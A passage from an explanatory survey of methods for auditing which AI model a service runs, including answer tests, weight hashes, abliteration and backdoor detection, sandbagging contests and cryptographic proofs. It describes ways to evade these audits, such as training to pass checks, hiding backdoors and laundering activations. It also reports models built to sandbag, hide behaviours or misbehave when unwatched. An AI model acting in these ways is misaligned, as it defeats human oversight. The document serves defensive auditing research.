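The false-accusation results are good on average but less secure than the word "certified" in the paper's title suggests. Lu and colleagues call a method valid in a given setting if its measured rate is statistically compatible with 5%, so a setting with a rate of 7.1% passed. That rate is an average over configurations. In the same setting, CertClaim rejected a quarter of the honest audits of the official 8-bit copy of Qwen3-Coder, probably because the serving software behaved slightly differently during calibration and during the audits. *API-TAIL*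 is stricter in this respect because it sets a limit of 10% for each honest endpoint, and the test has to meet that limit in at least 16 of 20 recalibrations.

### Costs, assumptions and ways around it

CertClaim needs far more preparation than a simple text comparison. One batch takes six agent runs, and calibrating nine configurations takes between 216 and 864 runs, each with up to 50 calls to the model. For an open-weight model, the word-choice evidence also requires 40,000 short local answers per configuration, or 360,000 for nine. Each audit then takes only six agent runs and about 800 short questions for word choice, plus any other questions the auditor adds. The preparation makes more sense for a marketplace or regulator that audits many sellers of one model than for a single customer.

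The method also assumes that an honest provider uses one listed configuration throughout the audit. A provider that uses an unlisted temperature may be falsely accused of swapping the model, and the auditor has to recalibrate when the serving software changes. For closed models, the reference is the developer's own service, so CertClaim can detect a swap by a reseller but not a change by the developer.

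Lu and colleagues accessed the closed models through a commercial gateway, which adds some uncertainty about which models they tested. They note, for example, that DeepSeek was temporarily sending requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1-Flash.

A provider could recognize the separate questions and send them to the real model. When Lu and colleagues simulated this for half of the word-choice questions, detection of the 4-bit copy fell from 100% to 15%. In a more elaborate attack, they trained a nine-billion-parameter model for 35 minutes on 8,000 recorded runs of Qwen3.5-27B and forwarded the separate questions to the original. CertClaim detected this imitation in 2.5% of audits with one batch of tasks and 35% with four batches. Drawing audit tasks from real software issues made the coding sessions hard to recognize but did not protect the separate questions.

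Five of the paper's seven authors list an affiliation with StepFun, a Chinese company that develops language models. Model developers benefit from tests that rarely flag honest providers and from tests that expose resellers of cheap imitations. None of the eight claimed models is StepFun's. Independent replication would be valuable, and the team plans to release its code if a conference or journal accepts the paper.

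### Tool choices as evidence

*AgentProv*, from the German research centre CISPA, tries to avoid false accusations by testing which tools a model chooses when several can do the same job. Each model tends to prefer some tools over others, and legitimate changes seldom affect these preferences.

1. Give the model a neutral request, such as scheduling a meeting for Thursday, and several calendar tools with different names but identical descriptions.
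2. Repeat the request 50 times, shuffling the tools each time, and record which one the model calls. Calling no tool also counts as a choice.
3. Do this for 20 different requests, on both the endpoint and the reference model.
4. Measure how far apart the two sets of choices are, and apply a permutation test.

If $p_{k,a}$ and $q_{k,a}$ are the shares of calls in which the two models choose tool $a$ for request $k$, the distance is proportional to

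$$\sum_k \sum_a (p_{k,a} - q_{k,a})^2$$

If one model splits its choices 70–30 between two calendar tools and the other splits them 40–60, that request adds 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 to the total squared difference. An audit takes 1,000 queries, costs less than a dollar, and requires only the name of each chosen tool, not the model's text.

AgentProv, model equality testing and the rank-based uniformity test each distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models. AgentProv did better than the other two when the CISPA team kept the weights fixed and added a system prompt. This table gives the number of models that each test wrongly rejected.

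| Added system prompt | AgentProv | Model equality testing | Rank-based test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Customer-service instructions | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Safety policy | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Agent-framework instructions | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

AgentProv did worst with the agent-framework instructions, which tell the model how to call tools. That is a serious weakness in a test for agents, though the numbers are small.

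It accepted the compressed 8-bit copies of two models and the 4-bit copy of one, but rejected the 4-bit copy of the other. Auditors therefore can't rely on it either to detect 4-bit copies or to allow them.

Lu and colleagues got much worse results with their own implementation of AgentProv. It rejected half of the honest Qwen3.5-27B audits and, across all eight claimed models, 20% of honest services in their default configuration. They suggest that its threshold does not allow for normal variation between sessions. Switching reasoning on or off may also affect tool choices more than a system prompt does. After calibration in all nine configurations, AgentProv's evidence separated every Qwen3.5-27B substitute from the honest services almost perfectly. However, its false-accusation rate was still too high on three of the closed models.

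An auditor who relies only on evidence that honest changes don't affect can miss some substitutions. For example, a test based only on tool preferences cannot distinguish the claimed model from a substitute with the same preferences. Calibrating in every configuration avoids this problem, because the auditor can then use evidence that is sensitive to the settings as well as the weights.

### Which part of the system changed?

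A rejection by CertClaim means that the service did not behave like the claimed model in any listed configuration. The cause could be a different model, an unlisted temperature or an unusual system prompt. Lu and colleagues recommend publishing the list of configurations, the significance level and the amount of testing along with any accusation.

Camargo calls this the inference attribution problem. Retrieved documents, changes to the model's internal activations and adjusted token probabilities can all shift a model's answers without changing its weights. Camargo proves that no general method can identify the cause from text alone, but accepts that log probabilities, response times or controlled experiments can narrow it down in particular cases.

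Billing records can help too. If a service charges for hidden reasoning tokens, the auditor can remove configurations without reasoning from CertClaim's list, and Lu and colleagues prove that this preserves the limit on false accusations. Prompt token counts, which helped Xi identify Ox Alpha, can also reveal hidden instructions. The CISPA team compared the counts reported by 75 OpenRouter endpoints with those expected from the models' official prompt formats, and 44% did not match. Because the provider supplies these numbers, they are better evidence of an undisclosed setting than of deliberate deception.

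The team then audited nine OpenRouter endpoints with all three tests. Model equality testing accepted one endpoint, the rank-based test accepted two, and AgentProv accepted seven. All three rejected the endpoint for Llama-3.2-3B, which reported 25 more prompt tokens than expected. A hidden system prompt could explain all three rejections, although the provider might also have changed the weights. All three tests also rejected the endpoint for Mistral-Nemo. Its normal token count makes a hidden prompt less likely, but the cause could still be compression, different sampling settings or another model.

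## What can an auditor tell from the weights themselves?

An auditor who has a model's files can check whether they exactly match the files the developer published, which no test of the model's answers can establish. If they don't match, comparing the weights will show where the two models differ. Working out what the difference does is much harder, and methods for finding hidden behaviour are still unreliable.

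### Hashes and signed releases

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody has a practical way to make two different files with the same code. Two people can therefore check that they hold the same 140-gigabyte model by comparing 64 characters per file.

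The auditor also needs to know that the hash came from the developer, which a digital signature can show. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for these signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation. The publisher lists every file in the release, such as the weights, configuration and tokenizer, with its hash, and signs the list with a private key. The auditor checks the signature with the matching public key, then recalculates each file's hash and compares it with the list.

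A company insider could still misuse the signing process. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends short-lived certificates tied to the signer's identity, along with a public log of all signatures. A company that watches the log can spot a model that an insider signed without permission.

A valid signature proves that the signer published these exact files. It doesn't prove that the model is safe or that a remote service is running it. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that the company signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and uses Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as an example. Verifying that signature proves that the files came from NVIDIA, but not that they match Meta's own release. The example version is tagged "bf16-tool-calling-fix", so the auditor has to record the tag as well as the model's name.

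File hashes can differ even when every weight is the same, because converting a model to another format, splitting a large file into several or editing a line of metadata changes the bytes. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate further, but not evidence of tampering by itself. A signature also doesn't show which model the files derive from, though CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, has proposed chains of signatures to record this.

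### Comparing weights one tensor at a time

A model's weights are stored in tensors, which are arrays of numbers with names such as "layer 12, attention output". The auditor can load both models and subtract each tensor in one from the matching tensor in the other. If only the file format has changed, every difference is zero. If someone has trained only a few layers, the differences are zero outside those layers. LoRA is also recognizable, because the difference in each matrix it changes has low rank, meaning that every row is a combination of the same few rows.

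The size of a change to the weights is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. An 8-bit copy differs from its original in most of its weights, but the 8-bit Llama model that Kübler and colleagues tested had an accuracy within 0.04 points of the original's.

A large difference in weights can have no effect on what a model computes. Suppose part of a model computes $3a + 5b$, where $a$ and $b$ are intermediate results. Storing them in the opposite order gives $5b + 3a$, which is the same number, but an auditor who compares the stored weights position by position will find that 3 has become 5 and 5 has become 3. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that anyone can reorder a model's hidden units in this way, which makes the weight difference large in every direction and can hide a real change.

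Two edits of the same kind can also have very different effects. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) separately removed two directions from a model's weights: the refusal direction, which Xu and Sheng use to trace lineage, and a direction at right angles to it. Removing the refusal direction made 75% of the model's answers to harmful prompts unsafe, compared with 0% for the other edit.

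### An audit for abliterated checkpoints

Hurtado designed an audit for platforms that host models uploaded by the public. It combines a model's activations with its weights to check whether someone has removed the model's refusals.

1. Obtain a trusted reference, normally the model from which the candidate derives.
2. Run the reference on 500 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one on a similar topic. At each middle layer $\ell$, compute the refusal direction $r_\ell$.
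3. Run both models on harmful and harmless prompts, and measure how far apart their activations are along these directions.
4. Subtract the candidate's weights from the reference's, and measure how much of the change consists of one pattern.
5. Combine the two measurements into a score, and flag the candidate if it exceeds a threshold.

For the activation signal in step 3, let $\mu_\ell^{(h)}$ and $\mu_\ell^{(s)}$ be a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The gap $g$ is the average over the $n$ middle layers, and the signal $\rho$ compares the candidate's gap with the reference's:

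$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell}\left(\mu_\ell^{(h)} - \mu_\ell^{(s)}\right)\cdot r_\ell \qquad\qquad \rho = \frac{g_{\text{candidate}}}{g_{\text{reference}}}$$

An intact model has a $\rho$ near 1, and abliteration pushes it towards 0.

The weight signal in step 4 uses the strengths $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of the patterns that make up the change to a matrix:

$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

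If the strengths are 3, 1 and 1, $E_1$ is 9/11, or 0.82. Simple abliteration removes one direction from each matrix, so $E_1$ is near 1. Ordinary fine-tuning usually spreads the change over more patterns.

To combine the signals, Hurtado converts each to standard deviations from its average over a calibration set, reverses the sign of $\rho$ and adds the results. Hurtado then chooses the threshold with the largest gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate on that set.

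The test set had 57 public checkpoints without working refusals and 37 harmless variants, such as ordinary fine-tunes and merges. Hurtado checked whether the threshold would work on unfamiliar models by setting it with one model family left out, testing it on that family, and repeating this for each family.

| Signal | Uncensored checkpoints detected | Harmless variants flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Activations alone | 83% | 27% |
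| Weights alone | 72% | 11% |
| Both | 90% | 11% |

The activation and weight signals work well together because they fail in different cases. The activation signal can miss edits that remove refusals along several directions at once, as some tools do, while the weight signal also reacts to simple, harmless edits. With a single threshold set on all 94 checkpoints, the combined audit missed four of the 57 it should have flagged and wrongly flagged five of the other 37.

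An 11% false-positive rate can make most flags wrong if most uploads are harmless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 uploads are uncensored. The audit would correctly flag about 45 of them, along with about 105 harmless ones, so 70% of its flags would be wrong. Hurtado therefore recommends reviewing flagged uploads manually instead of rejecting them. The 11% estimate comes from only 37 harmless variants, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%.

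The comparison also leaves out the simple alternative of testing how the models behave. Hurtado decided which checkpoints were uncensored by sending them harmful prompts and having another model judge the answers. A platform could run the same test and would get all 57 right, because that test defined the correct answers. Looking inside the model would be most useful when it has been edited but still refuses during testing. However, the test set excluded 14 checkpoints that were labelled as uncensored but still refused.

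### Where the abliteration audit fails

The easiest way to defeat the audit is to supply a false reference. If an uploader presents an already abliterated model as the original, the two sets of weights are similar and $\rho$ stays high. Hurtado tried this with two checkpoints, and both passed. Choosing the wrong reference by mistake does less harm. Comparing an abliterated chat model with the pretrained version instead of the original chat model lowered $E_1$ from 1.0 to 0.77, but the audit still flagged the abliterated model. A publisher-signed hash would protect against false references by letting the platform check where the reference came from instead of trusting the uploader.

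An owner who knows how the audit works can also train a model to pass it. Hurtado did this with a small Qwen model. After 600 training steps, both signals looked normal, with $E_1$ at 0.29 and $\rho$ at 1.82, yet the model gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test prompts. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell by only one percentage point. The result comes from one small model, but it shows that passing the audit does not rule out a deliberate attack.

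An auditor cannot tell from the weight signal whether someone has removed a model's refusals or strengthened them. After Hurtado restored an abliterated model's refusals with extra safety training, the model refused every harmful request, but $E_1$ was still 1.0. None of the 37 harmless variants had undergone such training, so the false-positive rate could be higher on a platform that hosts safety-hardened models.

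### What activation differences reveal

The abliteration audit tests for one known kind of change. Model diffing, a broader approach, compares two related models, often by running both on the same text and examining how their internal activations differ. An auditor can use it without knowing what the fine-tuning was for.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and looked only at the first five tokens of each. For each position $j$, they averaged the difference between the activations at the middle layer:

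$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\right)$$

They then translated $\bar\delta_j$ into the tokens it most strongly suggests. They also added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text, which exaggerates the effects of fine-tuning. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. For this model, $\bar\delta_j$ translated into tokens such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when they added a multiple of it to the activations, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced "a cozy cat coffee".

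To measure how useful this is, they gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out the purpose of 33 fine-tunes. Other agents could only chat with the original and fine-tuned models.

| Agent's evidence | Broad purpose identified | Most details identified |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 test prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 test prompts only | 39% | 1% |

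The traces are this clear because the training data was narrow. If every training example is about baking, a model can do better in training by always favoring baking slightly, even when the input is about something else. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad purpose. General training as a chat assistant left little or no trace. An auditor comparing two ordinary releases of a commercial model should therefore expect much less than 91%.

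Comparing the models' outputs can detect weaker traces. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on ordinary text, records which tokens' logits rose most at each position, and counts how often each token appears on these lists. This worked better than activation differences at every tested mixture of fine-tuning data and unrelated text, including one with twice as much unrelated text. On models with many implanted biases, it found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

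Some differences between models don't appear in their outputs on the texts an auditor tries. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model with a hidden assumption that its user was female. Neither of the two output-based methods tested found this assumption, and both reported only that the fine-tuned model gave shorter and poorer answers.

### Backdoors and matched controls

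A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues built five of them into copies of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. One backdoor made the model mention whales in its answers whenever the prompt contained a secret string. They then compared the weights, activations and outputs of each copy with those of the original model, and translated the differences into ranked lists of tokens.

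The best weight-based method put a word describing the backdoor among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. This result is useful for comparing methods, but it is not a detection rate, because a real auditor would not know which word to look for.

Half of the 12 settings used training that penalized the model for showing any sign of the backdoor on ordinary prompts. This largely hid the backdoor from the activation and output methods, which rely on such signs, but barely affected the best weight-based method. Reordering the hidden units hid the backdoor from the weight-based methods but didn't affect the activation and output methods. An auditor who combines weight-based methods with activation or output methods is therefore harder to fool, though an attacker could try using both tricks at once.

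Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two of their apparent discoveries turned out to be false. One method had ranked the trigger near the top of its list, but it ranked the trigger just as high for the control, which had no backdoor. The method had detected only that the trigger was in the training data. Comparing the suspect model only with its original could not have revealed this mistake.

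### Can auditors recognize a fine-tune with something to hide?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing tools on 56 models made for the purpose. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was then trained not to confess it. An AI agent investigates a model, makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any is right.

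With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had another model write many varied opening passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without access to the weights. Tools that use internal activations helped on some of the easier models, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, these tools did slightly worse than chat alone. None of the tools compared a model with its original, so we can learn little about model diffing from these results. Every target had something to hide, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model that hides nothing.

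*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an AISI contest to detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers and activations and decide which were sandbagging.

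The blue team classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three normal models. It then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, which raised its score to two out of five. Random guessing would get two or three right on average. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved normal models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. These are poor scores for experts with full access to the weights, although five models and one blue team are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the red team had designed the models to mislead.

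Training works better as a test if the auditor measures how easily a model learns a suspected behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on examples that openly show the behaviour, but update only a small, random share of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer updated parameters to show it everywhere. Some behaviours are harder to learn than others, so they divide the model's behaviour score after this limited training by its score after training all the parameters.

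The first test used five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review its answers, and the other never did. Ten prompting attacks could not tell the models in each pair apart, but training 5% of the parameters did so for all five pairs. The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had implanted, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's occasional false claims to have run code. Training 5% of the parameters achieved 64% of the full-training score for this behaviour, compared with 0% for lashing out at users or recommending hard drugs.

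The method also separated seven AuditBench models from their original, although Kane and colleagues had chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly. The auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour in advance and try several shares of the parameters, because no model learns anything if the share is too small and all of them do if it is too large.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to look for hidden behaviour without first guessing what it is. The auditor trains a clean public model to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs the copy and the suspect on new prompts and looks for those where their activations still differ.

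One of their suspect models quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The disagreement averaged 40 standard deviations above its level on ordinary prompts when a prompt contained the trigger, and three on prompts that nearly matched it. They also ranked 518 groups of prompts for each of eight backdoored models. The rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.91 on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first. A random order would have scored between 0.17 and 0.31.

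Those scores depend partly on the test prompts, because Haselhorst and colleagues added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an arbitrary string of characters. Some prompts will also rank at the top for a model with no triggers, so the auditor still has to run the top prompts on the suspect model and check whether it misbehaves.

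### When an audit finds nothing

A clean result means little if the audit could not have found a problem. The usual safeguard is a positive control, in which the auditor adds a known fault and checks that the test detects it.

*The Mask Is Not the Model* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows why the control has to use the same loaded copy of the model. The paper checks that when a language model processes text from left to right, its activations at one token do not depend on later tokens. The test runs a model on two sequences that differ only in their last token and compares the activations at all the earlier tokens. Any difference means that information has leaked from the last token to earlier ones.

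The test detected none of the 24 leaks that the team inserted into each of three Falcon-H1 checkpoints, although it had found all 192 leaks inserted into eight other models and identified the right layer every time. The difference of exactly zero that it first measured on the Falcon-H1 checkpoints is therefore not evidence that they had no leaks.

The Falcon-H1 models had loaded incorrectly and gave identical outputs for different prompts, so the test would have found no difference whether or not they leaked. The output values looked normal, but the software had warned twice during loading about unavailable or incompatible components. Kim and colleagues withdrew the three clean verdicts before publication and adopted a rule that a clean verdict counts only if the positive control passes on the same loaded checkpoint.

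The same rule would suit the other audits of weights. For example, if a checkpoint passes the abliteration audit, the auditor can abliterate a copy and confirm that its score rises above the threshold.

The known fault should also resemble the one the auditor is worried about. Kim and colleagues first used sequences of 48 tokens. They later found real leaks in two released models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, which process text in chunks of 256 and 128 tokens and leak only from one chunk to another. A 48-token sequence fits inside a single chunk, so a test using sequences that short could catch every inserted leak and still miss the real ones.

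## How can a provider prove which model produced an answer?

A provider can attach evidence to an answer that others can check. If the checker has the model's weights, the provider only has to share its random seed so the checker can repeat the calculation. A customer without the weights needs either a cryptographic proof, which takes roughly 40 to 95 times as much computing as generating the answer, or special hardware that reports what software it is running.

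### What outside testing cannot establish

If an endpoint and a reference model agree on 10,000 random prompts, an auditor can be 95% confident, ignoring noise, that they differ on fewer than about three in 10,000 prompts of that kind. On a service that answers a million such prompts a day, that allows up to about 300 different answers. The bound doesn't apply to other kinds of prompt.

A provider can make it practically impossible to find the prompts where it substitutes another model. It could use the real model for every prompt except those containing a secret password of 20 random letters. There are about $2 \times 10^{28}$ possible passwords, so an auditor who tried a billion a second would need hundreds of billions of years to try them all.

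*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result for classifiers, such as a model that approves or refuses loans. The supplier of any classifier can add a backdoor that checks whether small details of the input, such as the last digits of the loan amount, form a valid digital signature for the rest. When they do, the backdoor's owner controls the decision. An auditor who can query both the original and the altered classifier has no practical way to find even one input on which they differ. Seeing some validly signed inputs doesn't help the auditor make new ones, whereas anyone who sees a password can reuse it.

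The theorem assumes that nobody can forge the signatures, that the auditor has a realistic amount of computing time, and that the auditor can only send queries. Someone with both sets of files could compare their hashes and see that they differ.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that some backdoors can go undetected by an auditor who has all the weights and training data. This theorem assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, and it covers only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. It therefore doesn't show that backdoors in large language models are undetectable to someone with the weights.

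These results matter most when a provider is determined to deceive. A provider that swaps models to save money has to replace many answers, which ordinary tests have a reasonable chance of detecting.

### Checking an answer by replay

In a replay, the checker runs a trusted copy of the model on the prompt and the finished answer. Because all the tokens are already known, a single pass gives the logits at every position. Karvonen and colleagues note that a replay often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation does.

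Machines round numbers differently, so a checker's output usually won't match the provider's exactly. Karvonen and colleagues propose Token-DiFR, which measures how far each of the provider's tokens is from the one the checker would have chosen with the same random numbers.

It relies on how common serving software picks tokens. For each token $i$ in the vocabulary, the software draws a random number $g_i$ from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. It then picks the token with the highest total

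$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the token's logit and $T$ is the temperature. This procedure selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them.

Let $t^*$ be the token that the provider reported and $\hat t$ the one that the checker would have picked. The score is the gap between their totals:

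$$\delta = z_{\hat t} - z_{t^*}$$

The score is zero when the tokens match. The checker averages the scores over many tokens and caps very large ones so that a few cannot dominate the average.

Suppose there are three candidates, and the temperature is 1.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Gumbel noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 2.0 | 55% | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| "blue" | 1.5 | 33% | 0.9 | 2.4 |
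| "green" | 0.5 | 12% | −0.3 | 0.2 |

The checker picks "blue". The score is 0 if the provider also reported "blue", 0.3 if it reported "red", and 2.2 if it reported "green". A rounding error of 0.01 in a logit would not change the checker's pick. But a 4-bit copy might have logits of 2.3, 1.4 and 0.6, which give totals of 2.4, 2.3 and 0.3. It would answer "red", and the checker would record a score of 0.3.

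Without the seed, "red" would seem the most natural answer and "green" would be unremarkable, but the seed makes "blue" the only answer the checker should expect. Each token can therefore provide more information in Token-DiFR than in tests that compare distributions of text.

### How well replay works

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, collecting about a million tokens in each configuration. When the provider and checker both ran the claimed model with the same seed, over 98% of their tokens matched.

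Qwen3-30B-A3B was the hardest of the three. This table gives the AUC for detecting four faults in it when the honest examples came from two types of graphics processor.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit attention cache | Temperature 1.1, not 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
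| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The 4-bit result is very good for 300 tokens, only a few paragraphs of text. Karvonen and colleagues also calculated a stricter AUC, using only thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest batches. On this measure, where 0.5 still means guessing, the AUC for 4-bit weights was 0.977 with 300 tokens and 1.000 with 1,000.

The small temperature change was much harder to detect. On the stricter measure, Token-DiFR did no better than guessing, even with 10,000 tokens. In the example above, a temperature of 1.1 would change the totals to 2.11, 2.49 and 0.17, and "blue" would still win. When a small temperature change does alter the winner, the two totals are usually close, so the score is smaller than many caused by a change of processor. When the provider and checker used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect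 the temperature change reliably.

A simpler measure, cross-entropy, did detect the temperature change across different processors. It is the average surprisal of the provider's tokens under the checker's model, and it can be calculated without the seed. But a provider serving a 4-bit copy can adjust the temperature until the average matches the expected value. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, cross-entropy did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the copy. It therefore makes sense to use both measures.

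The good results depend on which software counts as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues also ran the unmodified Qwen3-30B-A3B with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, a widely used serving engine. Its average score was 0.06, slightly worse than the 4-bit copy's 0.05. They left this version out of the main comparison because they considered its behaviour too different to treat as noise. An auditor who had calibrated only on vLLM could have accused an honest provider that used Hugging Face's software. The two smaller models did not have this problem.

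At temperature 0 the noise term disappears, so anyone with the weights can use replay without a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this method to check five public services for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's score was close to the 16-bit reference score, and SiliconFlow's was close to the score of an 8-bit copy, as both companies' descriptions implied. The other three were further away. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference.

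A dishonest provider could serve the real model only at temperature 0. Checking ordinary traffic requires the provider to accept a seed from the customer and disclose how its software picks tokens. Karvonen and colleagues did not test their method on speculative decoding, a common speedup in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. They propose a version for this case that also needs a record of which drafted tokens the large model accepted.

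### Fingerprints of internal activations

Two copies of a model can choose the same token even if their internal calculations differ slightly. Activation-DiFR therefore compares activations. For each token, the provider multiplies its list of activations $a$, which has thousands of numbers, by a random matrix $P$ that reduces it to a few numbers. The checker recomputes the activations as $\hat a$, applies the same matrix, and measures the distance:

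$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat a \rVert$$

Random projections like this approximately preserve distances, so a short fingerprint keeps much of the useful information. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.9997 from two tokens. On the stricter measure, it scored 0.985 with two tokens and 1.000 with four.

However, the same experiment shows that a high AUC can be misleading. Activation-DiFR also scored about 0.87 for detecting a wrong seed, although the seed does not affect the activations for a given text. The detector had probably learned to recognize the type of processor, since the honest examples came from several setups and the faulty ones from only one setup. On the stricter measure, the score fell to 0.51, close to chance.

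*TOPLOC* (2025) describes an earlier fingerprint that records the largest activations in the model's final hidden layer and their positions, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The paper reports that it detected every unauthorized change to the model, prompt or precision with no false positives. But Karvonen and colleagues argue that its single threshold for all models misses small changes such as quantization. When they trained a separate detector on the same fingerprints, it recognized 4-bit weights from only a few tokens. So the threshold seems to be the main weakness, although they are promoting a competing method, Activation-DiFR. In their hardest test, both methods detected an 8-bit attention cache with an AUC of 0.999, but TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token and Activation-DiFR about seven.

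Both fingerprints can show that the model processed the text, but neither proves that the model wrote it. A provider could generate an answer with a cheap model, then run the real model over the finished text to collect genuine activations. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) calls this laundering.

In the earlier example, a provider that answered "green" could send a perfect activation fingerprint, because the activations at that position depend only on the text before it. Token-DiFR would give the same answer a score of 2.2. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two methods when the stakes are high.

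They also argue that laundering saves little because the provider still has to run the real model. This is only partly convincing, since processing finished text is often three to five times faster than generating it. A provider could still save a good deal if the first model takes little enough compute to run.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A customer without the weights cannot replay anything. A cryptographic proof lets the customer check the provider's calculation without repeating it.

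Suppose a provider claims that $AB = C$ for three matrices. The checker can pick a random vector $r$ and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which avoids multiplying $A$ by $B$. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix},\quad r = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

Then $A(Br)$ is (63, 143) and $Cr$ is (63, 145), so the claim is false. The last entry of $C$ should be 50. For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, multiplying $A$ by $B$ the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this check takes about 50 million. If the checker chooses the entries of $r$ from a very large set of numbers, a false claim will almost never pass.

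Proof systems for language models use more elaborate checks based on the same idea, and the checker doesn't need to see the matrices.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights. Like a hash, it is short and fixes one exact set of weights.
2. The provider runs the model and commits to the intermediate results.
3. The software derives the random numbers for the checks from a hash of those commitments, so the provider cannot fit its false claims to the checks.
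4. The provider sends the results of the checks as a proof, and the customer verifies it against the published commitment.

A zero-knowledge proof also hides the weights by mixing in random numbers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced one such system, FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers from institutions including EPFL and MIT. The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a system that proves longer answers but doesn't hide the weights.

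This table compares them with two earlier systems. The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the VerInf figures come from 凤凰网's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026). The systems ran on different hardware, so small differences in speed mean little.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
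| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s for one pass | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | 93,600 MB | 17.7 hours |
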